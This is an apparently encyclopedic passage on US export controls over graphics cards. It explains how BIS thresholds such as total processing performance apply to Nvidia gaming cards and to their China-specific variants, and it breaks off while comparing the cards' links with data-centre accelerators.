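# Export controls on consumer graphics cards and their use in place of data-centre AI chips

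## Why export controls on AI chips reach gaming cards

An export control is a law that forbids sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without the government's permission. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to its most powerful chips for artificial intelligence, chiefly to keep them out of China. Most graphics cards, the plug-in boards that draw the picture in a gaming computer, fall outside these controls, but the very fastest do not. Graphics cards do much the same arithmetic as AI chips, so a rule based on how much arithmetic a chip can do will cover some gaming cards unless it exempts them. Since October 2023 the US rule has covered some of those cards and exempted others.

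### Licences and the agency that grants them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) traces the agency's main powers to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That act covers shipments out of the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to chips that factories abroad make with US technology. Nvidia, the American company that dominates both graphics cards and AI chips, has most of its chips made in Taiwan, so the controls would miss most of its output without this rule.

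Entry 3A090 on BIS's list of controlled goods covers advanced computing chips. An exporter whose product fits an entry must apply for a licence (permission for a particular sale) before shipping to the countries concerned. BIS is likely to refuse the application if its review policy is a "presumption of denial", but could decide either way under "case-by-case review". Licence exceptions let an exporter ship without an individual licence on certain conditions.

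Export controls can therefore require a licence for a card without banning its export, though news reports tend to treat the two as the same. In October 2023 Nvidia disclosed that its top gaming card had come under the rule. PC Gamer's *No more Nvidia RTX 4090 GPUs for China* announced an export ban in its headline, but the article explained that Nvidia now faced extra licensing requirements, with no assurance that the government would grant a licence or respond in good time. The difference may be slight for a company planning its sales, but it matters more for policy because BIS can loosen or tighten a licence requirement without changing which chips it covers.

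### What the controls are for

The official purpose of the controls is military. In revising the rule, BIS (2023) argued that China wants advanced chips for AI models that would help its armed forces overtake those of the United States and US allies. Supercomputers improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and AI models could guide unmanned combat systems, recognise targets or support cyberattacks. BIS also cited surveillance and human rights abuses as concerns.

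The controls apply to all of China, not only to military buyers. BIS's reason was that China follows a policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian firms and the armed forces share technology, so an exporter can rarely be sure that a sale will serve only civilian ends.

One commenter objected that Chinese weapons mostly run on older chips made in China, which US controls barely affect. BIS replied that some weapons may not need the best chips, but that the most advanced weapons and the supercomputers that help design them do. Gaming cards matter less as parts for weapons than as a possible source of computing power for Chinese AI developers, because a buyer can in principle combine many lesser chips to reach a large total. In 2023 BIS added a measure of performance per unit of chip area to prevent buyers from matching the restricted chips with a larger number of small data-centre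 ones.

Officials have also described the aim more broadly, as holding back Chinese AI in general. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said in 2023 that the revised rule would "significantly slow" China's development of the next generation of leading models. The aim sounded more competitive three years later, when John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed a new rule as protection for "America's lead in the AI race" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

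Nvidia thinks the policy has backfired. It calls the curbs "outdated", as Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the curbs cut the company's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia has a commercial interest in looser controls, but BIS also accepted in 2023 that its restrictions might give Chinese chipmakers a chance to fill the gap.

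### Why a card for games can run a neural network

A game world consists of triangles, often millions of them, and each corner is stored as a short list of coordinates. When the player turns, the computer multiplies each list by a matrix, a grid of numbers that is usually four by four. Then it works out a colour for each pixel. A 4K screen has about 8.3 million pixels, so at 60 frames a second that is roughly 500 million colours a second. Hardly any of these calculations depend on the result of another. Designers therefore fill a graphics processing unit (GPU) with thousands of small arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on different numbers at once, while a home computer's main processor has a few much more versatile units.

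A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, requires the same sort of work. Each layer of the network takes in a list of numbers *x* and produces a new list *y*, mainly by computing *y* = *Wx*, where *W* is a matrix of parameters, the numbers that the model has learnt. To get one entry of *y*, the chip multiplies each entry of *x* by the matching parameter in one row of *W* and adds up the products. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs about 16.8 million multiplications for each list it takes in, and the chip can again do most of them at the same time.

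Since 2018 Nvidia has also built tensor cores, which are circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, into its gaming cards. Games use them to run a small neural network that fills in missing pixels after the card draws a frame at low resolution. Nvidia therefore couldn't remove this AI hardware without players noticing.

Nvidia sells related chip designs to different kinds of customers. A **consumer card** is a graphics card for gaming and home use, such as the GeForce RTX 4090 or 5090. A **workstation card**, such as those in the RTX PRO line, goes into the desktop computers of engineers and film studios. It often has the same chip as a consumer card but more memory. A **data-centre accelerator**, such as the H100, H200 or B300, is a chip for AI work in clusters of servers. These categories differ partly in hardware and partly in marketing, and US law uses both differences.

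How well a gaming card can replace a data-centre chip depends on the job. **Training** means computing a model's parameters from data. The chips run examples through the network, measure the error in the output, calculate how a small change in each parameter would reduce it, adjust the parameters and repeat. For a large model, thousands of chips share this work and must keep exchanging results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of their arithmetic. **Inference** means running the trained model to answer requests. The parameters stay fixed, and a single card is enough if the model fits in its memory.

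Whether a model fits in a chip's memory also depends on **numerical precision**, the number of bits (binary digits) used to store each number. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 32 gigabytes at 32 bits per parameter, 16 gigabytes at 16 bits and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Fewer bits mean coarser rounding, which inference usually tolerates better than training does. A chip can also often do about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long. Counting operations alone would therefore overstate a chip's performance at low precision, so BIS multiplies the count by the number of bits when it rates a chip.

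### From October 2022 to late 2026

BIS released the first controls on advanced AI chips on October 7, 2022, and aimed them at China and Macau. The controls did not cover gaming cards, because the original test measured both how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips, and gaming cards exchange data slowly. Nvidia responded with reduced versions of its accelerators for Chinese customers, including the A800, which was based on the A100.

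The revision of October 2023 closed that route. BIS said it had learnt of further chips with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models, and it based its new thresholds on arithmetic speed and chip area. These covered the A800 and, for the first time, a gaming card, the RTX 4090. BIS also extended the licence requirement to many other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, because it feared that chips would be re-exported from there to China. The same document created an exclusion for less powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centres, and a licence exception under the heading "Consumer-Grade ICs With AI Capabilities" (ICs are integrated circuits). BIS was clearly trying to control the most powerful gaming cards without restricting the rest. Nvidia said it expected no meaningful effect on its results in the near term.

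Nvidia then made **China-specific variants** of its gaming cards, cut down to stay under the US limits. One is the RTX 5090D V2, a reduced form of the RTX 5090.

The United States tightened the controls again in 2025, then loosened them. In January, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, set out a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and a control on the parameters of certain AI models. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Washington also restricted the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had made for China, but in July it assured the company that sales could resume, according to ICTbusiness' *China Ordered Domestic Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chips*. On December 8, President Trump announced a further easing, for the stronger H200. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final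 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a clear long-term trend towards wider controls, "albeit in fits and starts".

BIS formalised the H200 decision in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. Among other conditions, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product, and the Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers. In BIS's announcement of the change (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended it by saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

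Controls tightened, however, on computing power that Chinese companies obtain outside China. In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply these items to any company headquartered in China, wherever it takes delivery. In November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for supplying advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

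China itself added the RTX 5090D V2 to a customs ban list on May 15, 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Trivium China's *Beijing reportedly bans imports of some gaming chips* (2026). The reason is unclear. Jon Peddie Research's *Second best not good enough says China* cites Chinese graphics card makers who saw no benefit in the ban for the country's own AI chips, since the card had never competed with them.

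By late 2026, a Chinese company could not lawfully buy Nvidia's B300 and could buy the H200 only under licence. It could still buy some powerful workstation cards and the RTX 5080, which is one step below the top of the gaming range. Asia Times describes the RTX 5080 as outside the US controls.

### The dilemma over consumer cards

The exempt cards are among the few lawful ways left for a Chinese AI developer to obtain American computing power, because the better accelerators are barred or require a licence and renting computing abroad is now restricted too. Each card is weaker than an accelerator, but no licence officer checks who buys it or how many they buy. Chinese technology companies clearly want the hardware they are still allowed to buy. In October 2026, Reuters reported that three of them had ordered more than three million of a new workstation card, although those orders do not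 show that gaming cards would serve equally well.

Export licensing suits a trade in which a few large buyers place a few large orders and can document what they want the goods for. But hundreds of millions of people play games on computers, and someone buying one card in a shop cannot sensibly go through that process. BIS had this in mind in 2023, when it wrote that it had added the exclusion so that its widened thresholds would not "increasingly control" chips made for purposes other than data centres. Because the exclusion has a fixed ceiling and gaming cards get faster with every generation, BIS will have to keep choosing between raising the ceiling and letting the controls extend to ordinary gaming cards.

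Debates about controls on gaming cards often combine several disagreements. One is the technical question of whether consumer cards, as sold or after modification, can do the work of data-centre accelerators. If they cannot, exempting them from controls does little harm to security, and there is not much left to argue about. The answer may well differ between training and inference, and it also matters whether the cards can do the work at a similar running cost or only with, say, three times the electricity bill.

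Even if gaming cards can replace data-centre chips, the government may not be able to control them. BIS would need a rule that distinguishes a card used for gaming from the same card in a server rack, and a way to enforce it after shops have sold the cards. Changing the hardware may help. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times reckoned that most online players would see no difference between the RTX 5090 and its reduced version at 4K resolution, but that hobbyists who train or run AI models at home would notice one. This is one person's judgement of one card, but it suggests that a manufacturer can sometimes reduce performance more for AI users than for players.

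Restricting gaming cards would also harm players, shops, Nvidia and its competitors, and perhaps the American lead in chips that the controls exist to protect. Under the 2018 act, the government must use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy". One commenter quoted this passage to BIS in the consultation on the first controls.

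## How the US rule decides whether a graphics card needs a licence

Entry 3A090 classifies chips by how much arithmetic they can do, by that figure divided by the chip's area, and by whether they are "designed or marketed" for data centres. For gaming cards, usually only the amount of arithmetic matters, because a chip not meant for data centres is exempt if that amount is below a fixed limit.

### Total processing performance

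BIS defines total processing performance (TPP) in the technical notes to the entry:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The formula doubles this rate because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. 2 × MacTOPS is therefore usually the figure on the data sheet, in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) or teraflops (the same for numbers with a fractional part). If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter uses whichever gives the highest TPP. BIS gives the example of a chip exactly at 4,800, which does 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

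Advertised figures often need a correction first. Nvidia's tensor cores can skip half the multiplications if half of a network's parameters are zeros in a regular pattern, and Nvidia's headline numbers assume this "sparsity". BIS counts only the rate without it. The RTX 5090's advertised 3,352 "AI TOPS" assume both sparsity and 4-bit numbers, so the calculation is:

3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 = 6,704

The TPP is the same at 8 or 16 bits, and it also allows a fair comparison between generations. The RTX 4090's TPP is about 5,285, and the RTX 5090's is 27% higher. Nvidia's advertised AI TOPS make the RTX 5090 look two and a half times as fast, but the RTX 4090's figure of 1,321 was for 8-bit numbers, unlike the RTX 5090's.

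The RTX 5090 D's 2,375 AI TOPS give it a TPP of 4,750, and the RTX 5080's 1,801 give it a TPP of 3,602. *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20* (Tom's Hardware, 2024) lists a TPP of 4,707 for the RTX 4090 D. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second without sparsity, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800.

### Performance density

The other number is:

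Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The exporter measures its area in square millimetres and counts only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in recent high-end chips. A designer therefore can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older process. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4.

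The entry has two groups, each with two ways in:

| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

BIS intended 3A090.a to cover the most powerful data-centre chips and 3A090.b to cover weaker ones that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems.

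The density thresholds are strict for data-centre chips. A chip with a TPP of 4,700 would need more than 2,900 square millimetres of silicon, over three and a half times the area of an H100, to fall outside both groups. In practice, a data-centre chip must have a TPP below about 2,400 to do so. Nvidia's H20 accelerator for China is just under that limit, with a TPP of 2,368. Its die is as large as the H100's, so its density is only 2.9.

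### The exemption below 4,800

Gaming cards have twice that ceiling, because Note 2 to 3A090 exempts items that are not designed or marketed for data centres and have a TPP below 4,800. Density therefore never changes the result for a gaming card, which is exempt below 4,800 and falls under 3A090.a at 4,800 or above.

The table applies the test to several products, using die areas that Nvidia has published. The L4 is a small data-centre card for inference.

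| Product | TPP | Performance density | For data centres? | Position under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | yes | 3A090.a |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 8.9 | no | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | no | 3A090.a |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 6.3 | no | exempt |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 7.7 | no | exempt |
| RTX 5080 | 3,602 | 9.5 | no | exempt |
| L4 | 1,940 | 6.6 | yes | 3A090.a |

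Without the exemption in Note 2, every gaming card in the table would fall into the stricter group. The RTX 5080 has the highest density of them because its chip is small. The exemption therefore keeps most of the upper half of the gaming range out of the licensing system. A successor to the RTX 5080 that was a third faster would reach the ceiling.

The ceiling applies to each chip, so 3A090 requires no licence for 10,000 RTX 5090 Ds. Their combined TPP is about the same as that of 3,000 H100s, but the two sets would not be equally useful because TPP does not measure memory or the links between chips.

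### Two ways to get under the ceiling

Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D by switching off about one in nine of the RTX 4090's processing blocks. According to Tom's Hardware, this left 456 tensor cores instead of 512, and 14,592 general arithmetic units instead of 16,384. The memory stayed the same. In tests the site cited, the card was roughly 10% slower in AI work and 5% slower in games.

Nvidia was more selective with the RTX 5090 D, keeping all of the RTX 5090's general arithmetic units and reducing only the rate of the matrix operations used for AI, by 29%. Games depend mostly on the general units, so players lose little. The TPP formula doesn't favour this approach, since a manufacturer can meet the limit equally well by reducing the performance of the whole card.

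Both cards are very close to the ceiling. The RTX 4090 D would cross it with a clock speed only 2% higher than advertised, and Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia had never fully locked the card, so owners could overclock it to about the level of an RTX 4090. The entry uses the theoretical maximum rate, which it takes to be the highest figure the manufacturer claims in its documents, so overclocking by an owner does not count. Leaving out overclocking probably matters little for large AI clusters, whose operators have good reason to prefer stable machines to a few per cent more speed.

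### Why the RTX 4090 did not go to China under License Exception NAC

A gaming card with a TPP of 4,800 or more may still qualify for export to China under License Exception NAC (Notified Advanced Computing), which BIS created for such cards in October 2023. The exporter notifies BIS instead of applying for a licence. On its face, NAC covers the RTX 4090 and 5090. It also covers data-centre chips in 3A090.b, but not those in 3A090.a.

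BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* requires the exporter to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping, state the item's TPP and performance density, and attach a data sheet that shows how the item is designed and marketed. BIS then either confirms that the exporter can use the exception or requires a licence application. One notice can cover repeated shipments of the same item to the same end user, up to a stated value and quantity.

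Nvidia shipped nothing to China this way in the first months. Nvidia's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) listed the RTX 4090 among the products that needed a licence and said the company had received no licences to ship these products to China. It added that the NAC process "has not resulted in approvals" for customers there. Nvidia did not disclose how many notices it had filed or whether any concerned the RTX 4090.

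BIS had already indicated, in answers published in December 2023, that notifying it of an export would not amount to permission. *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements for Updated Semiconductor, Advanced Computing Export Controls*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, summarised the answers. BIS would consider the type of chip, the quantity and the buyer, and could require a licence even for a chip that met every criterion. It had no plans to publish a list of eligible chips. If BIS required a licence for an export to China, the application faced a presumption of denial.

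The paperwork would also have kept the card out of ordinary shops. BIS's *License exceptions*, a page of filing guidance, allows only one final recipient and one end user per notice, and no distributor may be a party. Gaming cards normally pass through distributors and shops to buyers nobody can name in advance. The exception BIS headed "Consumer-Grade ICs" therefore suits a company ordering a large batch for its own use much better than it suits consumers. Such a company is presumably the kind of buyer BIS worries about most.

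The RTX 4090 stayed out of China mainly because BIS had discretion over its export and the notice procedure didn't fit retail sales. In practice this was close to a ban, and it gave Nvidia a strong reason to design a card that needed no notice.

The rule is looser for other countries. In April 2024 BIS moved most of them into a separate exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), which requires a written purchase order but no notice. For instance, an exporter can use ACA to send an RTX 4090 to Vietnam, as long as the buyer is not part of a company headquartered in China. ACA also covers transfers inside China, so a card that arrived there lawfully can change hands without another notice to BIS. Other rules, such as those on military buyers, still apply.

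### Two false reports about gaming cards

In October 2023 the US government told Nvidia that the new controls applied to some products immediately instead of from November 17. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) explained that the earlier date applied only to products with a TPP of at least 4,800 that were designed or marketed for data centres. The RTX 4090 was not on Nvidia's list of those products, but it still came under the rule on November 17. TechSpot misread its absence from the list as a sign that the card might have escaped control.

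The opposite mistake followed in spring 2024, when Tom's Hardware reported that a new limit of 70 teraflops had banned the RTX 4090 D. It later corrected the article. The updated version of PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* also said the card was still legal to sell in China.

The 70-teraflop figure belongs to 4A003, an entry for whole computers, and is measured in weighted teraflops. To calculate it, an exporter adds up the 64-bit operations of all processors that share memory, then multiplies by 0.9 for vector processors (which apply one instruction to many numbers at once) or 0.3 for others. The RTX 4090 D does only 1.15 teraflops at 64 bits, so it rates at about 1. The confusion arose because the card does 73.5 teraflops at 32 bits, just above 70. Four H100s that share memory would rate at about 241.

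The limit was already in BIS's October 2023 rule, as a level below which computers generally need no licence. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), the document behind the reports, mainly corrected errors and clarified wording. One clarification slightly affected gamers. BIS explained in *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC's Access* that a computer needs prior notice if it contains a chip that does. This applies, for example, to a ready-built gaming computer with an RTX 4090.

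### Memory bandwidth and the RTX 5090 D V2

TPP and performance density both leave out memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory. This omission mattered because high bandwidth is valuable for inference. The H20's arithmetic was slow enough to stay within the rule's limits, but its memory bandwidth, about 4,000 gigabytes per second (GB/s), was higher than the H100's.

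In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to ship the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the requirement also covers any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

Nvidia later released the RTX 5090 D V2, which has the same TPP as the RTX 5090 D but 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32, and a memory bandwidth of about 1,340 GB/s instead of 1,790. The TPP ceiling can't explain this change, since the earlier card already met it. A limit on memory bandwidth might, but Nvidia's account of the April 2025 requirement gives no figure in GB/s, and the original RTX 5090 D had less than half the H20's bandwidth. Unless the "combination" of memory and interconnect bandwidth sets a much lower threshold than the wording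 suggests, the requirement as Nvidia describes it would not have covered the original card.

### Licences for accelerators since January 2026

The rule of January 2026 made memory bandwidth an explicit criterion for granting a licence, but not for deciding whether a chip needs one. BIS reviews licence applications for China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. AMD's MI325X accelerator is just under these limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s.

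BIS's definition of bandwidth expressly includes GDDR, the type of memory on gaming cards. On the two numbers alone the RTX 5090 would qualify easily, with less than a third of the permitted TPP and bandwidth. The other conditions make the route impractical for a card sold in shops:

- The goods must leave from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for shipments from other countries, so cards assembled in Asia would have to make a detour to the United States, where the laboratory would test samples from every shipment.
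- The total TPP of a product sent to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received of the same product.
- The exporter must describe the physical security at the buyer's site and list certain foreign customers who will use the chips remotely.

BIS expected only about 100 more licence applications a year as a result of the change.

An accelerator with more than twice the RTX 5090's TPP therefore has a workable legal route to China, while the gaming card has none that fits retail trade. This is arguably justified, because BIS can see who receives an H200 and attach conditions to its use. But a product's treatment no longer closely follows its computing power. The H200's route was narrow at first. Nvidia disclosed in early 2026 that it had received a licence for small amounts of the H200 but had not yet earned any revenue from it, and that the inspection in the United States made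 the chips liable to a 25% import tariff.

### How much the marketing test can do

For a chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800, the need for a licence usually depends on whether the chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres. The technical notes define TPP and performance density in detail but do not define this phrase. Either condition is enough to rule out the exemption, so a chip designed for gamers is not exempt if the seller also advertises it for data centres.

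The test clearly covers data-centre versions of gaming chips. Nvidia's L4 has the same chip design as the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card. The gaming card has more of the chip enabled and is faster, with a TPP of about 2,560 against the L4's 1,940. Yet Nvidia lists the L4 among the products that need a licence for China, while the RTX 4070 Ti is exempt. Note 2 refers to "items" and the entry to integrated circuits, so one could argue that a chip Nvidia sells in both forms is a data-centre chip in both. But Nvidia's list shows that the company classifies finished products rather than chips.

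A seller can therefore make a controlled chip exempt without changing its circuits. It can put the chip on a card with a fan and display outputs, sell it under a gaming or workstation brand, and leave servers out of the data sheet. This works for chips in the range where the exemption is most generous, where a change of label can do more to exempt a chip than a large cut in performance. It does not work for a chip like the H100, whose TPP is far above 4,800 regardless of its label.

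The buyer's plans do not affect a card's classification. An RTX 5090 D remains exempt under 3A090 even if its owner installs it in a server rack, although separate rules on particular buyers and uses may still require a licence. Under Note 3, a computer does not fall under the related computer entries just because it contains an exempt chip, and the note makes no exception for servers.

BIS has done more to verify chips' performance figures than to verify how they are marketed. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) responded to the risk that customers of chip factories would understate their designs' performance, which a factory cannot easily check. Under the rule, BIS presumes that certain advanced chips belong in 3A090.a unless a trusted firm designed them or a trusted company vouches for them. Nvidia and AMD are on its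 list of approved designers. The presumption helps against front companies that give false specifications, but it has little bearing on gaming cards with accurate ones.

The marketing test still has some effect. A company that wants data-centre customers normally has to advertise to them, offer support for servers and publish results for AI work, and it loses the exemption if it does. Going without that marketing is a real disadvantage where buyers have a choice of accelerators, but a much smaller one in China, where buyers have few lawful alternatives and already know what the chips can do. Chinese technology companies ordered millions of RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards in 2026, and it is very unlikely that they wanted them for desktop use. Critics have proposed new thresholds partly for this reason, but whether the label matters for security depends on how much the hardware differs from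 data-centre chips.

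## How gaming cards differ from data-centre accelerators, and what modification changes

Gaming cards trail the best data-centre accelerators in arithmetic, memory and, most of all, the speed of their links to other chips. An H100 does nearly five times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an RTX 5090, has two and a half times the memory and exchanges data with other chips seven times as fast. The RTX 4090 and 5090 do more arithmetic on paper than the H20, but they have much less memory. Some of these differences are physical, while others come from restrictions Nvidia places on its gaming cards through settings, drivers and licence terms. Chinese workshops and researchers have got round several of those restrictions.

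### The main figures

The table compares two gaming cards with three accelerators. The B300 (Blackwell Ultra) is from the same generation of Nvidia designs as the RTX 5090. Speeds are in teraflops, without sparsity.

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H20 | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 165 | 210 | 148 | 989 | about 2,500 |
| 8-bit speed | 330 | 419 | 296 | 1,979 | 5,000 |
| 4-bit speed (floating point) | none | 1,676 | none | none | 15,000 |
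| Memory | 24 GB GDDR6X | 32 GB GDDR7 | 96 GB HBM3 | 80 GB HBM | 288 GB HBM3E |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,008 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 8,000 GB/s |
| Fastest link to other chips (both directions) | PCIe, 64 GB/s | PCIe, 128 GB/s | NVLink | NVLink, 900 GB/s | NVLink, 1,800 GB/s |
| Error-correcting memory | not listed | not listed | yes | yes | yes |
| Maximum power | 450 W | 575 W | – | 700 W | 1,400 W |
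| Price | $1,599 at launch | $1,999 at launch | – | about $25,000 | about 1.7 times an H200 |

Most of the figures come from Nvidia's RTX 5090 white paper, H100 product page and description of Blackwell Ultra. The H20's memory figures come from a reseller's page, Viperatech's *NVIDIA HGX H20*. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps Blackwell B30A For China* quotes Reuters on the H20's NVLink connection. The 16-bit speeds for the H20 and B300 are estimated as half their 8-bit speeds, on the assumption that the ratio is the same as for the other chips.

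The price row is the least reliable. Nvidia announces launch prices for gaming cards, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Reveals Ada Lovelace GPU Secrets* and The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs* list, but it publishes none for accelerators. The H100 figure comes from an Amazon listing cited in a programmer's blog post, *Two AMD 7900XTX GPUs in a Tinygrad-Based Training Workstation* (2025). The B300 figure is derived from the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), which estimates that an H200 offers about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a B300 and 70% as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar. Both ratios imply that a B300 costs 1.7 to 1.8 times as much as an H200.

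At launch prices, a buyer pays about $9.50 per teraflop of 16-bit speed for an RTX 5090 and about $25.50 for an H100. But gaming cards often sell for more than their launch price. One programmer found an RTX 4090 on Amazon for $3,600, or about $22 per teraflop, which removes most of the price advantage over the H100.

In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) also found a large saving. They trained a small language model on RTX 5090s at Tsinghua University and calculated that the cards gave about 2.7 times as much arithmetic per dollar as an H200. The comparison favours the gaming card because it counts only the team's hardware and electricity costs for the 5090, spread over five years ($0.31 per card per hour), but uses a market rent for the H200 ($4.00 per hour), which also has to cover the provider's other costs and profit.

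### Arithmetic and the half-speed limit

A chip computes each entry of a layer's output by adding up thousands of products. If it keeps the running total in 16 bits, the total soon loses accuracy. In the common half-precision format, for example, 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048, because the format has no room for the extra digit. Training therefore normally uses 32-bit totals, even when the chip multiplies 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

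Nvidia's recent gaming cards run at half speed when they add up results in 32 bits instead of 16. The RTX 5090 reaches 419 teraflops on 16-bit numbers with 16-bit totals, but only 209.5 with 32-bit totals. The table lists the lower speeds. The RTX 4090 has the same limit. Nvidia's earlier white paper on that card showed the limit only for 16-bit numbers and gave the full 661 teraflops for 8-bit numbers, which the 2025 white paper corrects to 330.

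The limit is a commercial choice, not a property of the silicon. The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, uses the same GB202 chip as the RTX 5090. According to Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*, the workstation card has 188 of the chip's processing blocks active, 11% more than the gaming card's 170. Yet the RTX PRO 6000 does 504 teraflops with 32-bit totals, 2.4 times as many as the RTX 5090. None of the published teardowns of modified cards mentions anyone removing the limit.

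BIS's formula does not reflect the half-speed limit either, because TPP uses a chip's highest rate. By TPP, an H100 is 2.4 times as fast as an RTX 5090, but with 32-bit totals it is 4.7 times as fast. The RTX 5090 D has twice the H20's TPP, but it probably has the same half-speed limit as the RTX 5090, in which case it matches the H20 at about 148 teraflops with 32-bit totals. The higher TPP ceiling for gaming cards is therefore less generous than it looks, at least for training on Nvidia's cards. It would become more generous if Nvidia lifted the limit, which the TPP rule does not prevent.

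The RTX 5090 supports 4-bit floating-point calculation, which the H100 and H20 do not. The benefit depends on the software. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress knew of no leading AI company that trained large models at 4 bits. It also noted that older chips can get part of the benefit for inference by storing a model's parameters at 4 bits and calculating at 8.

### Memory size and bandwidth

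A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, which just fits on one H100 but needs at least three RTX 5090s. Even at 4 bits, or 35 gigabytes, the model is slightly too large for one RTX 5090. A developer can split a model between cards, but the cards then have to exchange results for every piece of text they process, so the speed of the links between them matters.

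Gaming cards have less memory than their chips can support. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, while the RTX PRO 6000 uses the same chip with 96. Similarly, the RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, while Nvidia's L40, a data-centre card with the same chip, has 48. Memory size is thus largely a product decision, and the one that Chinese workshops have reversed most successfully.

Bandwidth is harder to change. It depends on how many data lines connect the memory to the chip and how fast each line works:

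bandwidth = data lines × bits per second per line ÷ 8

The RTX 5090 has 512 lines at 28 gigabits per second each, which gives 1,792 GB/s. Its memory chips sit around the processor on the circuit board, where there isn't space for many more connections. The accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the processor. The B300 has 8,192 lines, 16 times as many as the RTX 5090, though each runs at less than a third of the speed. A workshop can't add lines to a gaming card, because the circuits that drive them are part of the processor.

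Bandwidth mainly affects inference. To produce the next word or part of a word for one user, a chip must read nearly all the model's parameters from memory but does only about two operations with each, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed but 19% more bandwidth. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* that one of the accelerators Nvidia had designed for China, evidently the H20, was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. The RTX 5090 does more arithmetic than the H20 but has less than half its bandwidth, so it's a poor replacement for the H20 in this kind of work.

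### Links between cards

Links between chips matter most in training, where the chips constantly exchange results. NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, lets an H100 exchange 900 GB/s with its neighbours. The RTX 4090, RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 lack the hardware for NVLink, so they communicate over PCIe, the standard slot that connects a card to the rest of a computer.

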